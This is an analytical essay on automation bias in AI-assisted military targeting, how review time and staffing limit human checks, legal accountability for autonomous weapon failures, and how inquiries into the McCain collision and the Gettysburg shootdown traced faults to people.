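| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 86 seconds | 24 hours | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 250 |

A reviewer with half an hour might examine a recent image, check for civilians nearby and look at where the original report came from, but one with 20 seconds can do little more than read the label. A second, independent review of every target would double the number of shifts.

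Faster software usually comes with a smaller staff. Before the Iran campaign, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting team of 20 and performed about as well as a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift and did nothing else, they would have about 14 minutes of combined working time for each of 1,000 targets, while 2,000 people would have 24 hours.

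Extra analysts do not help if one commander has to approve every target. The commander still has 86 seconds for each one and has to trust the analysts' work in the same way as the software's. Commanders can delegate approval to ten officers, but then less senior people accept the risk.

The published figures do not show how long anyone in the Iran campaign spent on a target. The 1,000 are targets that the system generated and prioritised, not necessarily ones that aircraft or missiles hit. Some may have been air bases that analysts had studied for years. Kahn and colleagues, relying on Bloomberg's reporting, write that the United States attacked "thousands" of targets in a short period. They add that information reached senior commanders for decision in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. This faster delivery may have given the commanders more time to think or simply brought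 the next target sooner.

The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which could be true at every checking time in the table. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September, months after the strike on a school in Minab, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

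A similar dispute concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that searched databases for suspected fighters in Gaza. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the first weeks, and reports described approvals in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the outcome to the confidence level commanders chose to accept.

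Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 people could manage in 30 eight-hour days. An army at war can find 26 people, so if the reviews were that short, the speed of the software does not explain why. It is harder to find 26 people who know enough to judge a name and have evidence from outside the program.

Even correct recommendations can change a war if there are many more of them. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) considers how these systems shape people's responses and how they expand the scale and speed at which forces can find and attack lawful targets. An army that used to run out of known targets after a week may now keep attacking for months. Reviewers who check recommendations one at a time are unlikely to notice this change, because each recommendation may be correct.

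### Why rare failures are the hardest to catch

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army general in charge of Patriot training asked Hawley's laboratory, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley answers that people cannot stay highly alert for long while nothing unusual happens, and that an operator who has not been actively involved needs time to work out what is going on. Operators also lose skills when the machine does the work.

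More accurate software can make operators more likely to miss its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more errors of automation bias with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Boredom is part of the explanation, but so is the amount of checking needed to find each error. Suppose an officer spends five minutes checking each recommendation and catches every error. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the officer finds an error every 100 minutes on average. If one in 1,000 is wrong, finding an error takes about 83 hours, and a tired officer with other work will probably stop checking long before then.

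Officers also have reason to doubt themselves. Suppose they object to 90% of wrong recommendations and mistakenly object to 2% of sound ones.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | 1 in 20 is wrong | 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Justified objections | 45 | 0.9 |
| Mistaken objections | 19 | 20 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 70% | 4% |

The officers are equally good in both columns. But in the second, a commander who has overruled 20 objections and been right every time will find it hard to take the next one seriously. The remedy is to respond to an objection with a simple second check, such as taking one more photograph, rather than ignoring it or treating it as a veto.

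### What training, displays and slower work can do

Hawley wants operators to practise on difficult cases, including ones in which the system is wrong, until they know when to trust it. Before 2003, Patriot training rewarded crews for completing drills by rote. The Army later added incidents like the two shootdowns and taught trainees to question the computer's labels. But by 2017, courses were hardly longer, crews still moved on before they became proficient, and similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision, and he calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, are more hopeful and argue that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias. The cadets'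 results support this argument for a short task with frequent errors, the conditions in which Hawley would expect people to do best.

A unit can also plant errors so that they are less rare. If an officer reviews 50 recommendations a day, one of them can be a deliberate mistake. If the officer approves it, the software blocks it before it reaches anyone who could act on it. This keeps the officer looking for errors and measures what share of them the officer catches. Suppose an officer catches 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%, over 40 days and also finds seven real ones. Then there were probably about ten real errors, three of which got through. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

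Displays can support the earlier steps. A large sign saying "AUTOMATIC: READY WILL FIRE" might have saved the F/A-18. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs get people to check the output independently. For example, the reviewer can record a judgement before seeing the recommendation, as in the aircraft experiments, though this takes time and the reviewer can still defer to the recommendation afterwards. A second reviewer who cannot see the first one's answer also helps. If each independently misses 30% of errors, only 9% get past both.

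Adding displays can backfire, because operators have to watch each new indicator. Ding describes a 2017 collision between the destroyer *John McCain* and an oil tanker that killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers who add automation without considering its effect on operators used to older equipment.

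When the enemy does not set the pace of targeting, a commander can limit it. Ten reviewers on duty at all times, each spending 20 minutes on a target, can finish 720 targets in a day. If the software proposes 1,000, the other 280 have to wait unless the commander adds people or shortens the reviews. A rule made before the campaign can forbid shorter reviews. Reviewers should take urgent targets first, such as a rocket launcher that is about to fire, and spend the time they save on targets that can wait, such as a barracks that will still be there tomorrow.

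No such rule could have given the Patriot crew more than a minute, so the only way to help them was to do some of the checking earlier. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF signal with a controller after take-off. The British board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF signal during its mission, so a check after take-off would probably have exposed the fault before the aircraft reached Iraq.

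## Why the law holds people answerable for what machines do

Legal duties in war belong to states, organisations and people. A commander must check that a target is military, and a sergeant must refuse an order to shoot prisoners. Software that carried out the same order would breach no duty, because it has none. If an automated gun shoots at the wrong aircraft, an army can repair or scrap it but cannot hold it legally responsible. Punishing the gun would also be pointless, because it owns nothing that a court could take and would not suffer from imprisonment.

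A gun also cannot really be part of a chain of command, where a superior gives orders, expects reports and can demand an explanation. Retraining a model after an error looks a little like disciplining a soldier, and it may do more to prevent the next error. But retraining does not explain why anyone sent the weapon there, or give the relatives of the dead an apology or compensation.

In November 2019, a meeting of the states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which are listed in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). The United States, Russia, China and Israel all attended. Under one principle, human responsibility for decisions on using weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This applies to a weapon's whole life cycle, so it covers the people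 who design and test a weapon as well as those who fire it. Under another, policymakers should not describe these technologies as if they were human. The principles are not a treaty, and governments affirmed them without limiting what later talks could decide.

Article 36 (2019), a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, found the statement about accountability useful but arguably too obvious. It complained that commentators, including some opponents of autonomous weapons, keep assigning human duties to machines, for example by arguing that such weapons "will not be able to apply the rules on proportionality". Those rules forbid attacks likely to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. A rifle cannot apply them either, but nobody objects to rifles for that reason, because the duty belongs to the person who fires.

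In the UN negotiators' draft of December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), "States, parties to armed conflict, and individuals" remain answerable. The expert group agreed on elements of a future instrument in September 2026, according to a UN transcript. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group's work until 2028 includes recommending whether the instrument should be legally binding. For now, existing law determines how a state or a person is held responsible for a failure.

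### How a failure reaches a person or a state

In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has to prove that the accused committed a forbidden act with the required state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, it is enough that the accused knew it would happen "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have read to mean near certainty. An officer who deliberately sends a drone at a crowded market is as guilty as one who shells it. If the drone mistakes the market for a barracks, and the officer did not expect that to happen, the prosecutor cannot prove intent or knowledge.

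Some courts accept less than intent. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not. People are reckless if they know about a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a careful person in their position would have noticed.

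This connects accountability with predictability, since both depend on what people can know about a weapon's behaviour before they use it. The less anyone can foresee, the harder it is to prove either kind of fault. But if people know that a weapon is unpredictable, using it may be reckless.

Command responsibility makes superiors answerable for their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must prove that troops under the commander's effective control committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly. The prosecutor must also prove that the commander knew or should have known about the crime, given the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. This standard of knowledge is easier to meet than intent, but the doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. If a corporal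 launches a drone in order to hit a market, the colonel in command may have to answer for not stopping the corporal. If nobody intended to hit the market, there may be no subordinate's crime for the colonel to answer for, however careless the colonel was. Lawyers could treat the drone as a subordinate by analogy, but they would then have to explain how a commander's duty to punish subordinates applies to a machine.

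Military discipline covers much smaller faults. Under American military law, service members can be convicted of dereliction of duty even if nobody died. The prosecutor must prove that they had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, deliberately or through neglect. A superior can also reprimand officers or remove them from their posts without a trial. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship is in a negligent collision. She loses her command because authority over a ship includes responsibility for it. Filler adds that the Navy removes leaders who have not built a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision, rather than punishing leaders for every failure.

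Unpredictability matters less in a disciplinary case, because the usual questions are whether an officer trained the crew, reported faults and used the weapon within its limits. But an army judges its own people by its own procedures, so if the procedures were bad and everyone followed them, there may be nobody to discipline.

A state is responsible if conduct that counts as its own breaks one of its international obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out this test in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which do not generally require proof of fault. The conduct of soldiers on duty counts as the state's own, even if they exceed their orders, so a government could hardly argue that a drone its troops launched had acted by itself. Proving that the state broke a rule is harder. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to do everything feasible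 to verify their targets, but it does not forbid every error. Lawyers disagree about how far an honest mistake excuses a state. If its troops took every feasible precaution and a fault that nobody could have foreseen still killed civilians, the state may have broken no rule. Even if the state did break a rule, the victims' relatives will usually need their own government to bring the claim.

Investigators may also be unable to establish what happened. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, accepts that people make mistakes too, but argues that others can usually identify and understand them. With an AI system, it may be impossible to find out what went wrong, and therefore to decide who was responsible. Filler replies that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that software can record the information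 it used and the options it rejected. He says such a record provides evidence for holding a commander to account, though it isn't accountability in itself.

Both are probably right, because they address different questions. A log may show that a drone gave a minibus a score of 0.93 as a rocket launcher, but not why. Engineers need to know why in order to repair the software, but a court may need to know only how often such errors happened in tests and who had seen the results.

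### Two majors and one minibus

Suppose a brigade has drones that search a stretch of road and attack rocket launchers without human approval. In clear weather, the software mistakes one in 10,000 civilian vehicles for a launcher. In fog, it mistakes one in 50. One foggy morning, a major sends a drone to look for a launcher that scouts have reported. The drone passes 29 civilian vehicles, then attacks the 30th, a minibus, and kills four people.

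With 30 civilian vehicles on the road, the chance of attacking one of them before finding a launcher was 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, if the errors were independent. In clear weather it would have been 0.3%.

Major Lind had read a test report that gave the 2% rate, and she knew how much traffic the road carried. She did not want to hit civilians, and a 45% chance is far from certainty, so a charge of intentionally attacking them would probably fail at the ICC. The prosecutor would have a strong case in a court that accepts recklessness, because Lind knew about the risk and could have waited for the fog to lift. The test report would be the main evidence against her.

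Her best defence would be that the risk was justified. Suppose the launcher was about to fire on a town, and the only other available weapon was artillery that would have killed three civilians on average. If every vehicle on the road carried four people, the expected toll from the drone was 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 deaths. Filler argues that a commander who rejects an AI-enabled weapon that would reduce civilian harm also bears some moral blame. But this defence fails if the launcher was empty and the fog would have cleared in two hours.

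The legal position changes if Lind sends 20 drones, each along a different road with 30 civilian vehicles. On average, nine of the drones will attack one of those vehicles, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 180,000. She is then almost certain that civilians will die, though she cannot know which ones. The court would have to decide whether the attack was indiscriminate, or whether the expected harm was excessive compared with the military gain. A commander who knows how a weapon behaves on average can therefore be almost certain that using it many times will harm civilians, which makes a conviction easier.

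Major Moss launched the same drone in the same fog, but nobody had given him the 2% figure, so he was not reckless about it. According to Boothby in his Lieber Institute article, commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within any limits set out in the legal review or the instructions for use. If the drone's instructions allow use in all weathers, Moss is probably blameless, and investigators will turn to whoever wrote them. If they restrict it to clear weather, he ignored a limit, and not knowing the figure won't help him much.

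If the instructions do not mention fog, whether Moss was negligent depends on what a careful major would have asked. Every officer knows that cameras work badly in fog. But Moss might reasonably have expected the drone to find nothing and return, not to attack a minibus.

| Kind of case | What matters | Lind | Moss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime requiring intent and knowledge | Whether the major meant to hit civilians or was almost certain it would happen | Weak with one drone, stronger with 20 | Fails |
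| Crime based on recklessness | Whether the major knew about an unjustified risk | Strong if she could have waited | Fails unless he knew of the danger some other way |
| Dereliction of duty | Whether the major neglected a duty | Strong if her orders required her to avoid such risks | Depends on the instructions for use |
| State responsibility | Whether the armed forces took feasible precautions | Strong if waiting was feasible | Possible, because someone in the armed forces knew the rate |

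Command responsibility would not help against a more senior officer unless the major had committed a crime.

Since ignorance protects Moss, an officer who suspects the test results are bad has a reason not to ask for them. A rule that punishes officers for what they should have known reduces this incentive, and so does a procedure that puts the fog figure on the first page of the mission form. But the warning has to be specific. It would have been hard to blame a Patriot crew in 1991 for failing to act on the Army's vague warning about run times.

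If Moss is not to blame, the tester who left the figure out of the instructions may be, or the official who approved the drone for fog without asking for tests. But suppose the testers had shown the drone 50 civilian vehicles in fog and it had attacked none. A drone that attacks 2% of civilian vehicles in fog would pass that test 36% of the time. The testers might have reported in good faith that they had found no problem, and whether they were negligent would then depend on whether 50 vehicles were enough. If the attack happened in a rare type of fog nobody had thought of, even the complaint that they tested too few vehicles might fail.

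### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers argue that learning machines will make cases like this common, and that nobody will be responsible for the harm. Andreas Matthias set out the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their arguments can be combined as follows:

1. People are fairly responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
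2. Some machines cause harms that neither their makers nor their users could foresee or control.
3. The machines cannot be responsible themselves.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harms these machines cause.
5. Armed forces fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for the people they kill.
6. So armed forces should not use such machines as weapons.

In ordinary life, people tend to blame others only for what they could have foreseen and controlled. Few would blame a driver whose brakes failed the day after an inspection because of a crack nobody could see. Matthias thought that learning machines would often put people in this position. The maker of an ordinary machine knows what it will do and can explain this in a manual, and a user who ignores the manual takes over the responsibility. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may develop behaviour that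 no manual describes. Matthias concluded that society would have to stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

Sparrow asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. He thought it unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the buyer that the machine could choose wrong targets. The more independently the machine chooses, the less they determine its choices, and he compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thought it equally unfair to blame the commander if the machine really chose its own targets. He argued that the machine cannot be held responsible either, because punishment requires suffering and a machine cannot suffer. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control completely but do not understand enough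 to be fully responsible.

The second premise applies to fewer weapons than it may seem to. Most current models do not learn after release, and people can often foresee a weapon's rate of error even when they cannot foresee a particular error. Lind could have calculated the 45%, even though she could not have known that the drone would attack that minibus. Sparrow had in mind machines more independent than her drone. His argument is most convincing for a weapon that keeps changing, or for a fault that reasonable testing would not have found.

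Ordinary weapons also have unforeseeable faults. When a shell with an invisible crack explodes over a friendly trench, people may call it an accident without concluding that armies should give up artillery. A defender of the argument can reply that unforeseeable errors may be much more common with learning machines, and that armies would knowingly choose to use them anyway. But armies that know this have foreseen at least part of the danger.

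### Replies to the argument

One reply is that anyone who deploys a machine knowing that it is unpredictable answers for the risk. On this view, it is enough to foresee the kind of harm, even if the particular harm is unforeseeable. The law has long treated animals in a similar way, without requiring anyone to predict whom the animal will injure. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) cites the principle of scienter, which makes owners or handlers legally responsible when an animal they know to be dangerous injures someone.

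An ancient siege they describe also shows the limits of this reply. In 266 BC, the defenders of Megara covered pigs in tar, set them on fire and drove them among the besieging army's elephants. The elephants panicked and fled, which broke the siege. Afterwards, the army's commander kept pigs with his elephants so that the elephants would get used to them. He could perhaps have pleaded surprise after the first stampede, but a second would have been his fault if he had done nothing. Similarly, the reply works well for a drone with a known weakness in fog and less well for the first failure of a new kind. Everyone knows that AI systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions, but that knowledge may be too vague to justify punishing a major for a particular death. It is also unclear whether people should answer only for taking the risk or for the death as well, since two majors could take the same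 45% risk and only one of their drones might hit a minibus.

Filler goes further and denies that the technology creates an accountability gap. In his view, any gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. The law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons, so they may not use a system that nobody can reliably understand in the conditions at hand. If they authorise it anyway, they are to blame. When a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, he argues, commanders exercise their responsibility earlier, by choosing its targets and limits.

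This is persuasive for Lind's drone, whose users could have kept it on the ground until the fog cleared. But Filler, like Sparrow, would forbid the use of machines that really are unpredictable, though for the opposite reason. Sparrow objects that nobody could fairly answer for the harm, while Filler thinks the people who authorised the weapon would have to answer for it. Filler also has to explain what happens when commanders reasonably believe that they understand a system and are wrong.

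Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. Suppose a tester tries the drone on only 50 vehicles to save a week, an official approves it for all weather on that evidence, and Moss asks no questions. Each contributed to the deaths, and a civil court could make them pay 50%, 30% and 20% of the damages. But a criminal court cannot convict each of them of part of a crime, so a prosecutor might decide that none of them did enough to deserve punishment. And if all three had taken reasonable care, there would be no fault to share.

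Officers could instead accept responsibility in advance, as a captain does on taking command of a ship. On this view, people can be answerable for harms they did not control. This works well when answering means giving an explanation or losing a post, but badly when it means prison, because signing does not make an innocent person guilty. It is also unfair if the person who signs has no real choice, such as a private ordered to switch on the gun. Filler warns that senior leaders can plead a lack of knowledge or control and leave the blame with operators who had no practical way to intervene. The person who signs should therefore be senior enough to see the test results and delay the weapon.

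Campaigners would rather restrict the weapons than separate responsibility from control. At the UN talks in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the draft's statement that machines cannot take over accountability, but argued that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. This supports Sparrow's first premise. It is hard to say how much control is enough. Lind chose the road, the hour and the type of target, and she could have waited, but she did not control which vehicle the drone attacked.

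The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof offers a different solution in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation. Crootof accepts that an autonomous weapon could cause a serious violation of the law of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes that the state using the weapon should pay anyway, so that someone answers for a death even when no one is to blame. In a later article, she extends the proposal to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

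States have already accepted liability without fault for space objects. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches one must pay for the damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. Under a similar rule for weapons, the relatives of the people in the minibus would only have to prove whose drone it was and what it had done. They would not need to find the test report or prove what Moss should have known.

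That could still be difficult in a war in which both sides fly similar drones and deny responsibility. States would also have to agree to the rule, and those that use such weapons most have the most to lose. Payment might not change their behaviour either. If a state pays $100,000 for each death, a $10 million repair that prevents 20 deaths would cost five times as much as the compensation. A higher payment would give the state more reason to make the repair, but nobody would have to explain a decision not to make it. Crootof's proposal would add to criminal law without replacing it, so a reckless commander could still go to prison. If everyone was careful and people died anyway, payment is probably the best remedy, because it helps the relatives without falsely blaming anyone.

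### Rules that name someone in advance

Armed forces can reduce arguments about responsibility by deciding who will answer before anything goes wrong. For example, the Department of War's September instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), keeps developers and their teams fully accountable for code they produce with AI tools. It also requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to safety or security. It treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", whose use relieves neither the developer nor the government of responsibility.

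Suppose an AI tool rewrites the part of a drone's software that keeps it inside its permitted area, and the new code treats a missing position as zero metres from the centre. When jamming cuts off satellite navigation, the software calculates that the drone is at the centre of its area, and the drone crosses the boundary. The developer who approved the change cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the tool wrote it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes the wording of the Pentagon's instruction as a sign that staff could face consequences if things go badly, though its passage on AI does not specify a penalty.

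The department also requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that developers used to generate or test software. Investigators could use this record to find other programs written with the same tool's help. Code from AI tools must go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as code that people write. Early research and prototypes are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use, and the services can ask for exceptions.

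Accountability on these terms is fair only if developers have time to check the code. A developer who has to approve 5,000 new lines in an eight-hour day has less than six seconds for each. The manager who set that workload should share the responsibility, but the instruction mentions only developers, their teams and the government.

The rule also does not cover every failure of an AI system. The code in the drone that attacked the minibus may have been faultless, because what the drone recognises depends on numbers set during training. For AI-enabled capabilities such as this one, the department's services and agencies must define measurable performance benchmarks, verify the results before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. Because this duty falls on an organisation, if nobody had measured performance in fog, investigators would still have to find out whose job it was to do so.

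The "Accountability" clause in NSPM-11, the June order on AI in national security, does not settle this either. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as preserving "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". CFR likewise reads it as placing accountability for AI use within the military chain of command, not with an outside regulator.

Under the White House order's accountability clause, commanders and agency heads answer only for "these obligations", meaning the duties on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and the ban on embedding ideological bias in AI. The order separately requires reliability, but doesn't name anyone who must answer for an unreliable system.

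A commander who let a language model search Americans' private messages without authority would therefore be answerable under the accountability clause. The order does not give the people whose messages were searched a new right to sue, so they would have to rely on the Constitution or another law. The clause would not apply to Lind's attack on the minibus, but she could still face a court-martial or lose her post because the order leaves the law of war and military discipline in place.

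## How inquiries trace a failure to people

Before a court-martial can judge an officer for a machine's failure, someone has to establish what the machine did and what the officer could have done about it. A safety board, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), looks for causes to prevent future accidents and does not assign blame. A command investigation, which the armed force runs itself, can also recommend punishment. The two may agree on the facts of the same accident but lead to very different consequences for the people involved.

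### The steps of an inquiry

Suppose the code transmitter on the platoon's quadcopter fails one night, the gun shoots the quadcopter down, and a falling fragment wounds a soldier in the trench. An officer from another regiment arrives the next morning to investigate.

The officer's first job is to preserve the evidence. This includes copying the gun's memory before the manufacturer's technician installs an update, collecting the radio recordings and the broken transmitter, and interviewing the soldiers separately before they can influence one another's accounts. Civil investigators work similarly. After a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia in 2018, NTSB investigators helped read the flight recorders, take apart a sensor that had been removed from the aircraft before the flight, and simulate the aircraft's behavior, according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.

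Next, the officer puts the events in order, which is hard when each device keeps its own time. The gun's log records the shot at 02:14:18. On the radio recording, the pilot finishes shouting "that's ours" at 02:14:15. The sergeant needs two seconds to reach the switch, so if the clocks agree, the sergeant had just enough time to prevent the shot. If the gun's clock runs two seconds ahead of the radio's, the sergeant had only one second. The sound of the shot on the radio recording may show how long the sergeant had.

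The officer then has to separate the machine's fault from human acts. Engineers can feed the recorded data back into the same version of the software. If the software labels the quadcopter as hostile again, but as friendly once they add the code that the broken transmitter failed to send, the transmitter explains the label. To judge the sergeant, the officer can show the recorded display to ten other trained sergeants who don't know how the night ended. If eight of them also let the gun fire, the display or the training is probably more to blame than the sergeant. The comparison is still a little unfair to the sergeant, because people in a test expect something to go wrong.

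Sometimes a machine works as designed and still leads people to make mistakes. Endsley, a specialist in human factors, told a House committee that investigations of the Lion Air crash and a later 737 Max crash in Ethiopia had highlighted how important her field is in design, testing and certification.

Investigators then ask who had both a duty to prevent the wound and the means to do so. The sergeant had the duty, but perhaps only one second to act. The pilot could have tested the transmitter in a minute before take-off, if any checklist required it. The company commander could have moved the digging. The manufacturer knew that the gun would treat a friendly drone with a dead transmitter as hostile, and could have said so on the first page of the manual.

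Finally, the officer recommends repairs and, where someone failed in a duty, discipline. The Navy's report on the 2020 fire aboard the USS *Bonhomme Richard* contained more than 1,000 findings of fact, 242 opinions and 139 recommendations, and it listed 36 people for accountability actions, according to the U.S. Pacific Fleet. Separating facts from opinions lets a reader accept that a valve was shut but doubt that a particular officer should have known. The Navy also charged one sailor with arson, but a military judge acquitted him in 2022.

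### What an AI system has to record

An investigator can ask a sergeant what happened but has to rely on records for the software. Four kinds matter most:

| Record | What it shows | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as images, messages and database entries | What the system received | They cannot tell a misreading from bad information, or repeat the run |
| Model version, settings and surrounding software | Which system was running | They may test a system that behaves differently |
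| Output shown to the operator, with the time | What the person could have noticed | They cannot tell whether a warning reached anyone |
| Operator's actions, with the time | What the person opened, changed or approved | They cannot tell a careful check from a quick click |

The screen may show something different from the model's output. Suppose a model gives a lorry a score of 0.58 for being a rocket launcher, and the display shows a green "CONFIRMED" for any score above 0.5. The operator who approved the strike looks reckless if the log keeps only the score, while a log with only the green label makes the model's score seem higher than it was. Investigators need both records to see that the fault lies in the display.

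Investigators also need to interpret records of an operator's actions carefully. An approval after three seconds is good evidence that nobody checked the target, but an approval after four minutes is weaker evidence that somebody did, because the officer may have spent the time on a phone call.

For a language model, the inputs include the officer's question, any hidden instructions and every document the software retrieved. The same inputs may produce different text each time, so investigators can run the request 100 times. If the false sentence appears in 30 of the answers, the staff should have found the error in testing. If it never appears, the model probably produces it less than 3% of the time, and the error is harder to blame on anyone.

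A drone can easily store video of its flight, since 20 minutes at eight megabits a second fills only 1.2 gigabytes. But an attack drone destroys its memory when it explodes, and jamming may prevent it from transmitting anything first. The ground station's record then ends when the link fails, just as the software takes over. The unit that launches the drone should at least keep the launch settings and an exact copy of the software, and the drone could try to transmit its last image and label before it attacks.

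The armed force also has to decide who keeps the record. If only the manufacturer has a copy, the force depends on a company that may be at fault, and if only the unit has one, people under investigation can delete it. Automatically sending a copy to another command solves both problems, as long as crews leave the recorder connected, which the American Patriot crews did not do in 1991.

### USS John S. McCain: screens that worked as designed

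The collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* with the tanker *Alnic MC* on 21 August 2017 involved automation but no AI. Before dawn, the destroyer was overtaking the tanker in the Singapore Strait. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the engines at the same time, and ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the engines. While using a touch screen to transfer engine control to the lee helmsman's station, a sailor unintentionally transferred steering there too.

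The helmsman found that his wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. Without his small corrections, the ship began to turn left, towards the tanker. The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the throttles of the two propellers were not linked, so the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, and the ship turned faster. The collision came three minutes and 19 seconds after steering control was transferred. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

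PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision* reprints the NTSB's 27 findings. The steering did not malfunction, but it was in a backup mode that let one station take control without the other's agreement. Pressing an emergency button would have restored control and probably avoided the collision. But the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control, the training did not ensure that the crew could do it, and the lee helmsman was acutely fatigued. The board also found that the design of the touch screens made the sailors' errors more likely.

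The NTSB's summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, gives the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to poor training and procedures. It lists the backup mode and the crew's mistakes as contributing causes. The touch-screen design appears among the findings but not in the statement of probable cause.

The Navy's report found multiple failures and called the accident preventable, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Releases Report*. The Navy removed the captain and his deputy, citing the captain's poor judgement and the deputy's poor leadership of training. After a series of accidents that year, it also removed the fleet's commander and two other senior officers. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018, Professional Mariner reports. So did a chief petty officer responsible for training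 on the steering system. Nobody who designed or bought the touch screens is known to have faced discipline, although the Navy announced in 2019 that it would replace the screens with mechanical controls.

A commentator on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog accepted that "Command is Command" but argued that the probable cause began well beyond the ship. Both points are fair. The captain decided to rearrange the controls close to other vessels, which the NTSB found raised the risk of an accident, when he could have done it an hour earlier in open water. But he could not have redesigned the screen, and the lee helmsman could do very little about the screen or his own lack of sleep.

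### USS Gettysburg: a captain with a false picture

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18 jets, which were returning to the carrier, for anti-ship missiles and fired an interceptor at each. The two aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. The interceptor fired at the second jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

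As in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, equipment that should have identified friendly aircraft had failed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the Navy investigators' findings. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had broken down repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions kept dropping out. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis, these warships' automated combat system.

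People had failed as well. Nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Its crew had not helped plan that day's mission and believed all friendly aircraft had landed. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the carrier group's watch officer did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order would have come too late for the first jet but might have prevented the second shot, about a minute later.

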